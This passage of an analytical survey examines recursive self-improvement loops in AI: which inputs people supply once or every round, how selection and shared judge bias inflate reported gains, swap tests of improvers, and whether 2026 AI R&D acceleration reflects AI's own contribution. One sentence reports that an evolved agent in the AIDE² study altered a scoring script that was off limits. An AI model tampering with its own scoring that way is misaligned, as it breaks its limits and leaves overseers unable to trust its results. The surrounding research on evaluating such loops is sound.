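"Zero-data" thus describes only the problems used in reinforcement learning. Absolute Zero's main experiments started from Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had pretrained on up to 18 trillion tokens. With random weights, the same loop would almost never write a program that runs, so there would be almost nothing to reward. AlphaZero could start from random weights because even random legal moves eventually bring a chess game to a result. Absolute Zero also reports larger gains from larger starting models, with improvements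 of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models may simply learn better, but they also bring more knowledge from pretraining.

In AlphaEvolve, people contribute most by supplying the problems and the scoring functions. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested many of them and advised on how to pose them. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of the problems and improved on it in about 20%.

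AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to do one of the computations used to train Gemini, the family of models it is built on, and this cut training time by about 1%. This closes a loop, but engineers had to choose that computation as a target, and a 1% saving does not speed up the next round much.

The starting knowledge is the hardest contribution to assess, because a system may already contain the answer in some form. Ritchie (2001), in *Assessing Creativity*, calls the examples that guide a program's construction its inspiring set, and proposes judging a program partly by how far its products differ from that set. Lenat had applied a similar test to AM, and only two of its ideas passed. He counted an idea as new only if neither he nor the user had known it, since his heuristics might otherwise have encoded a path to it without his noticing.

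A language model's inspiring set would have to include its training text, which nobody can read through, so it is hard to show that an ordinary solution is new to the model. Proofs of famous open problems are the clear exception, because no training text contained them.

### Inputs given once and inputs needed every round

A loop can depend heavily on people and still run fast, if they do their part at the start. Suppose people spend F hours setting up a loop, and each round then takes m hours of machine time and h hours of a person's time. Over n rounds, the average time per round is

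F/n + m + h.

The setup time per round shrinks as the rounds accumulate, and faster computers shorten the computation, but the human review takes just as long. Eurisko ran for about 12 hours between reviews. If each review took Lenat an hour, a round lasted 13 hours. A computer 100 times as fast would have cut this to 1.12 hours, making the loop less than 12 times as fast. No computer could have made the loop more than 13 times as fast, because each round would still have included the hour of review.

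By this measure, human contributions differ most importantly in how often people have to renew them. People supplied the 146 concepts and the starting fleet once, but Lenat's reviews recurred. A loop like Absolute Zero needs pretraining only once, however much human text that pretraining used. Training with a teacher needed fresh solutions in each round, and people had to keep repairing the harness of Wang's robotics loop.

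Whether people contribute to every round can depend on what counts as a round. AlphaEvolve may test thousands of edits to solve one problem, all against a scoring function that people supply once. If a loop is supposed to move from problem to problem, people have to write a new scoring function each time.

An input that people supply only once can also stop being useful. AM could keep running on its original heuristics, but once they stopped producing good concepts, someone would have had to supply new ones. Absolute Zero's three types of problem could also stop being useful. So although a one-time input doesn't slow a loop down, it may determine when people have to contribute again.

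This distinction also changes how to read a trend that Chen, Wang and Qu describe. Earlier systems often criticized their own answers unaided, while most newer ones rely on an outside signal, such as running the code or consulting a solver. Chen, Wang and Qu call this a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability. But a solver that people install once takes no human time in later rounds. Because a loop that uses one goes wrong less often than a loop that judges itself, it may also need people less often.

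### Agents that do research

A large team of agents can need little human attention when the problem and the method of checking the answer are fixed. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). If the researcher worked ten hours a day and three dozen agents ran around the clock, they could give each hour of an agent's work at most about 40 seconds of attention.

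In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which finished in 24 days. They averaged about 625 pages of the human proof a day. One person reading a page every five minutes would need 52 hours to read that many, so the proof checker must have done most of the validation.

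In both projects, people had supplied the theorem and a proof of it, a very large contribution that they made only once. The agents did more than translate these proofs into formal ones. The work on finite groups exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, that had to be corrected to complete the formal proof. People's recurring contribution was direction. The hours they spent on it are a poor measure of its value, because a single decision about how to divide a proof among the agents could save weeks of work. Neither project was a self-improvement loop, but a loop could organize its research in the same way.

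Agents have also taken over some of the work of inventing methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. As the title indicates, though, researchers already understood these failures well enough to measure them. Someone would first have to notice a failure that nobody has described and work out how to measure it. The comparison also uses the agents' best methods, and a system that can test many ideas against a measure looks better when judged by its best idea than by its typical one.

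The broadest claim is Anthropic's estimate, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading research is a more demanding standard than writing code. Chen, Wang and Qu cite Anthropic's report that Claude was already writing over 80% of the company's merged code in May.

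Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Models can overrate output like their own, so the 26% figure is less certain than the direction of the change. A bias that was equal in both months could not by itself have produced so steep a rise.

Even if the 26% figure is exact, it implies a speed-up of only about 1.35 under simple assumptions. If the share of work measures the share of time, Claude's 26% took no time, and the other 74% went at its old speed, then the whole would take 74% as long, and 1/0.74 is about 1.35. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. At a share of 90%, the same calculation gives a speed-up of ten, with the remaining human work taking all of the time.

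Outsiders can't fully account for what people contribute to the loops at such a company. Chen, Wang and Qu note that they see the most advanced work only through what the companies publish, so they know least about how the companies select results.

### Human researchers inherit a culture too

Listing pretraining as a human contribution may seem unfair, since no scientist starts from nothing either. A mathematician inherits notation, theorems and a sense of which questions are promising. Lenat defended AM with this comparison. He described its heuristics as hindsight gathered from mathematicians, and added that a major purpose of a university mathematics education is to instil the same heuristics in students. Ritchie observes that people who judge human creativity rarely consider how someone arrived at an idea, and give little weight to whether the person worked unaided.

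The objection is right about inputs that people supply only once. A model doesn't have to be pretrained again before each new proof, just as a mathematician doesn't have to repeat their education before each new theorem. A system that inherited its starting knowledge can still make its own discoveries and improve itself.

Recurring inputs are different, although people need them too. Supervisors suggest problems to students, referees check papers, and colleagues point out when an approach has failed. An individual researcher is no more autonomous than most of the loops in the survey. But mathematicians as a group provide these inputs for one another, and no outsider has to choose their problems or rescue their failed projects. The fair comparison is therefore between a research community and a large population of agents. The teams that formalized the two proofs could divide the work among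 dozens of agents, but people still chose the theorems and directed the effort.

Mathematicians inherit a culture that earlier mathematicians made, so their community renews its own starting knowledge, whereas a language model inherits a culture made mostly by people. A loop that improves a single model needs that input only once. If each round produces a new generation of models, every generation also needs a record of what has happened and what people have observed since the last one. Agents can write part of that record, including new proofs and the results of experiments they run, but the rest has to come from people.

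## What evidence would show that a loop has escaped

Most studies of self-improvement loops report that the final system scores higher than the first one. A higher score is evidence that the system improved, but it is little evidence about whether the loop will keep working or has become any better at making improvements.

### Five claims about a loop

Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate five claims that researchers make about self-improvement loops and match each with the experiment needed to test it.

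| Claim | Experiment that would support it |
|---|---|
| The product is better | Compare the first and final systems on tasks that nobody used to choose changes, versions or settings, with a grader independent of the loop's own judge |
| Gains accumulate | Score the system after each round on one fixed set of such tasks |
| Gains repeat | Run the whole loop at least twice from the same start and report how much the results vary |
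| The improver is better | Give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, and compare the systems they produce |
| Improver gains grow | Repeat that comparison over many rounds and count the total cost |

A loop whose improver never changes can still produce a better system, add to its gains each round, and repeat this in a second run. Ordinary RLVR is such a loop. An improver can also get better without raising scores when the system it works on is close to its ceiling.

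ECG-RSI, a recursive self-improvement loop for reading heart recordings, shows why gains need to be measured after every round. Over three rounds, its error rate on the problems that supplied its feedback fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. On seven outside benchmarks, it gained 13.07, 3.01 and then 0.38 points, and it did worse on three of them in the last round. Comparing only the first and last systems would have shown a gain of about 16 points, but not that progress was leveling off.

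Recursa's rise from 30% to 55% on the law firm's test tasks is evidence that the product improved. Zhu and colleagues describe the loop as recursive self-improvement, but they kept its model and harness fixed. The part of Recursa that proposes changes could improve only through its stored text, such as its notes on earlier rounds. To show that these notes made it a better improver, someone would have to give the early and late versions the same skills to work on and compare the results.

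### How a loop in which nothing helps still shows progress

Suppose a loop tests 99 changes and none of them makes any difference. Each version's measured score is its true ability plus a random error, and the loop keeps a version whenever it beats the best score so far. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original. The second must come out on top of three equally good versions, a 1 in 3 chance, and the last must come out on top of 100. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

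1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

With 1,000 useless changes, the loop accepts 6.5 on average.

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring of many versions can report a gain even when all the versions are equally able. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest scorer among 100 such versions scores 2.51 standard errors above its true ability on average. If each version can solve half of the tasks and is tested on 60 of them, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, so the loop would report a gain of about 16 points. The average gain on new tasks would be zero.

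About 1.9 of the 4.2 accepted changes come from the first nine proposals and 2.3 from the other 90. The curve for a loop that never improved anything would therefore look like the curve for one that improved quickly and then approached a plateau.

The calculation assumes that each version's error is independent. Real loops usually test all versions on the same tasks, which makes the errors similar and the false gains smaller. If the errors were identical, the loop would accept nothing. The result is therefore a benchmark for comparison, but real loops do show false gains. When the developers of a system called Athanor retested 23 of its best candidates, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later scores.

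The Mendel Gödel Machine's accuracy on the 60 tasks that guided its search rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The harness was then frozen and tested on two other sets of programming problems, where it gained 10.0 and 13.3 points. Some of the difference must come from the change of benchmark, but the 42-point gain alone would badly overstate the improvement.

Testing on fresh tasks is the simplest protection against an inflated score. Researchers can also run the same loop with shuffled feedback to measure how much selection alone raises the score, or accept a change only when its advantage is too large to be noise. One such acceptance rule, REUSE, also lets researchers use the same test tasks repeatedly. In its developers' experiments, REUSE produced no false acceptances, compared with up to 20.7% under existing methods.

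### When the audit shares the judge's mistakes

New tasks don't help if the person or program grading them makes the same mistakes as the judge inside the loop. Let b be the amount by which the loop's judge overrates a system, and let λ be the fraction of this bias that the outside grader shares. On average,

audited gain = true gain + λ × (increase in b).

In Zhou's self-play study, the share of answers the judge accepted rose by 22 points while accuracy stayed at 20%, so the whole rise was due to the judge's bias. An outside grader that shared half of that bias (λ = 0.5) would have reported a gain of 11 points. Zhou's tests with judges from other model families show that choosing a different model doesn't guarantee a λ of zero.

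To measure λ, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as a test suite or a panel of experts. Programming and mathematics have such references. Loops depend most on model judges for essays and research proposals, which often lack a reliable reference. Without one, researchers can't tell how much of an audited gain is real.

### Why one run cannot show that the improver got better

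Chen, Zhu and Zheng use an example to illustrate a different problem. A system passes through two states, A and B. It scores zero in both, but B is much easier to improve, perhaps because its code is better organized. Any improver would raise the score by 0.1 from A and by 0.8 from B. In the run, an earlier improver works on A and a later one works on B.

| Starting state | Gain with the earlier improver | Gain with the later improver |
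|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | ? |
| B | ? | 0.8 |

The improver appears to have become eight times as good, although the two improvers are equally good. If the later improver would have gained 0.5 from A, it really would be better, but the run would look the same. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that more runs can't distinguish these cases if the state of the system determines which improver it has, because no run fills in the missing entries.

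The swap test fills them in.

1. Save a complete copy of the system at some round, along with an earlier and a later improver.
2. Attach each improver to its own copy, so that everything else is identical. Equal scores are not enough, as states A and B show.
3. Give both improvers the same budget, and state whether that means computation, tokens or number of proposals.
4. Test the resulting systems on tasks that neither improver has seen.
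5. Repeat the comparison, preferably from several starting systems, because an improver may be better at one and worse at another.

When one program both does the tasks and edits itself, researchers can compare an old and a new version by having each improve the same third program. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a frozen improver is also useful, but its two runs pass through different states, so it measures whether letting the improver change gives better results over a whole run.

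### How often researchers run these tests

For the census, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched a large preprint archive up to 17 October 2026 for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173, of which 114 reported the results of running a loop and 90 described their own loop as recursive self-improvement.

Fifty-four of the 90 (60%) tested the result on tasks that were not used to choose it, and 20 (22%) audited two or more reruns. Thirty-three (37%) compared the loop with another use of the same budget, such as making more attempts with the original system. Of the 45 that claimed accumulating gains, 27 audited more than one round or saved version.

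Twenty-six studies claimed to have produced a better improver, the boldest of the commonly made claims. Of these, 23 reported a related comparison, and the new method performed better in 22. But only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with a matched budget. Three more used the same starting point without stating that the budgets matched, seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, and nine made other comparisons, such as one that froze the evaluator.

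A language model did most of the coding behind these counts. It read each paper and proposed values for 30 items, with pointers to the supporting passages. A person who had not seen those values then coded 30 randomly chosen studies. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174 of them. The model's first values matched the settled ones 81% of the time.

Its mistakes tended to make the studies look better. In the checked sample, 45% of the studies that called themselves recursive self-improvement had tested on tasks that weren't used for selection, and 14% had audited reruns, so the 60% figure is probably too high. The count of four swap tests is more trustworthy, because a person independently coded every study that claimed a better improver. The two codings agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng then applied a stricter definition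 of "same start" than either coding had used.

A search for one phrase also misses similar loops that go by other names. In a separate set of 20 well-known works, mostly from outside the search, eight claimed a better improver and only one, STOP, ran a swap test with a matched budget.

### What the swap tests found

STOP starts with a short program that asks a language model to improve other programs, then applies this program to itself. Its developers gave the original and self-improved versions the same new tasks and starting solutions. The self-improved version did better with GPT-4 as the language model, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A loop that improves the improver with a strong model can therefore fail to improve it, or even make it worse, with a weak one.

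MetaRSI made two copies of one system and had the original improver work on one and the updated improver on the other. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. The design is good because the test used sealed data and equal budgets, but confirming a 2.3-point difference takes a great many tasks.

Sivia, which learns drawing skills, had its initial and learned updaters revise the same skill, and the learned updater did better. In MASS, the first improved model was better than the original at redesigning a workflow for the same tasks. But one of the two outside models that judged the results had also written the practice tasks. MASS's scores on two executable benchmarks also fell, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

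A fifth study, AIDE², ran a swap test but did not claim to have found a better improver. It ran an agent the loop had discovered and one people had engineered three times each from the same start. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. An evolved agent in the same study also altered a scoring script that was supposed to be off limits.

The census did not count the transfer experiment in Hyperagents as a swap test, because it moved the agent that does the tasks together with the meta-agent that edits it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved the two agents separately in a version dated November 3, after the census closed. The agents came from runs on paper reviewing and robotics, and the new task was grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The meta-agent stayed fixed during the 50 rounds of each run.

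| Task agent at the start | Meta-agent | Median gain over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 |
| Transferred | Original | 0.100 |
| Original | Transferred | 0.620 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 |

Replacing the meta-agent while keeping the original task agent raised the gain from 0.0 (95% interval 0.0 to 0.130) to 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660). This is a swap test, at least if the budget is measured in rounds, and it is good evidence that the meta-agent learned something useful outside the fields it practised on.

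The size of the gain is misleading, though. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so the gain from fixing the format included all the grading ability the language model already had. A better test started the loop from a working grader that people had built. After 200 rounds, a transferred meta-agent had raised the grader's test score from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

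The head start also mostly disappeared in longer runs. When the meta-agents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the gains in the improver were growing, the gap should have widened, unless both groups were held back by the same limit. Hyperagents thus supports the claim that the improver got better, but not that each better improver produces a still better one.

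### A test for each old limit

A successful swap test doesn't show which of the symbolic programs' limits a loop has escaped. Each of the five diagnoses predicts a different kind of failure, so each needs its own test.

To test whether a loop has escaped the limit of a fixed vocabulary, researchers could save its concepts after 5, 10 and 20 rounds and give each set to a fresh copy of the same learner, with the same budget and the same unfamiliar tasks. If the loop has escaped, later sets should keep making new tasks easier, and recent concepts should build on other recent ones. AM would have failed this test because it could not repeat on numbers the step that took it from lists to numbers. The test is easy to run on a library of code like DreamCoder's. With a neural network, researchers would have to compare whole sets of weights, which mix concepts with everything else the network has learned.

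Testing whether a loop has escaped deductive closure requires two copies of it, one that receives new measurements and one that only computes. Both would predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. If the copy without measurements does just as well, its answers followed from information it already had. In mathematics the question is about search, so the test is whether a later version can solve problems that an earlier version misses even when given, say, 100 times as much computation. As with pass@k, the result applies only to the budget tested.

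Researchers could test whether a loop's evaluation is grounded by running two copies from the same saved round. One would keep its usual human help, such as deleting bad rules and repairing the harness, and the other would run alone. An outside check would score both copies. If the unattended copy's own score keeps rising while its outside score stalls, the loop still depends on people to judge what counts as better. The run has to be much longer than the usual time between interventions. Eurisko could work for 12 hours without Lenat, so a 12-hour test would not have shown whether it depended on him. Researchers would also need both scores for every round, which only 10 of the 90 studies in the census reported.

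The test for match cost is to increase the stored knowledge tenfold and repeat a fixed set of tasks. Compute per task and accuracy should both stay flat. Accuracy matters because a search of a skill library can stay fast as the library grows but stop returning the right skill. The added knowledge should come from related tasks, since an agent can easily ignore random filler. If the loop stores knowledge in weights, the test should also count training compute and recheck what the model knew before. Doorenbos's 1995 experiments, in which Soar systems learned more than 100,000 rules, were a demanding version of the speed part of this test.

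To measure metalevel overhead, researchers could have every new version of the improver work on the same starting system. They would add up the compute used to propose, test and choose changes, and divide it by the audited gain. Because the starting system never changes, a rise in compute per point of gain can't be due to the system nearing its ceiling. An improver that finds better changes but needs ten times as many tests to recognize them may be no better overall.

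A loop can pass one test and fail another. A chess loop could keep improving forever without needing more resources for each improvement, yet learn nothing about the world. A laboratory loop with excellent instruments could use almost its entire budget deciding what to try next.

### Whether the acceleration of 2026 is evidence

The largest loops are the AI companies, which use their models to help build the next ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a base model gives to the token that comes next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

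*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) now falls by about 14% a year instead of 2%.

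This is strong evidence that the base models got better, because the test data stayed the same and no judge was involved. It is much weaker evidence about why they got better. OpenAI's computing power, its researchers' ideas and their AI tools all changed together from one model to the next, as the improver and the starting state do in the two-state example.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require self-improvement. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use. gw presents this as the default explanation, not an established one. If it is right, progress should slow again once the backlog is used up, whereas a loop driven by AI research should keep its pace or speed up. The pace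 of progress over the next few models would help distinguish the two, although a company could also keep up the pace by buying more computers.

Computing power alone probably doesn't explain the acceleration in AI research. A comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the acceleration to more efficient use of computation. But either people or AI systems could have found those efficiencies.

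Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what modern loops do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. RLVR could therefore improve enormously without changing the loss curve, unless the resulting models help researchers pretrain the next ones.

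Two broader capability indices stayed on trend while loss did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. An earlier acceleration was just as hard to explain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that it came within a few months of heavier reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and models that write out their reasoning.

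The most direct attempt to measure AI's own contribution is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal information from the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. At the bottom of that interval, AI's share could be a speed-up of as little as 15%. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's estimate of AI's share.

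A company could separate the causes by experiment. Training a model with the methods of early 2026 and the computers of late 2026 would show how much the computers contributed. To separate the contributions of people and AI, the company could give two similar teams the same training code and computing budget, one with its latest model as an assistant and the other with a model from a year earlier, and compare the losses they reach. This would be a swap test of the AI part of the improver. It would be expensive, and it would be imperfect because researchers, unlike software, can't be restored to an earlier state. Both teams would still remember what they had learned since the older model was current, including anything they had learned from the newer one.
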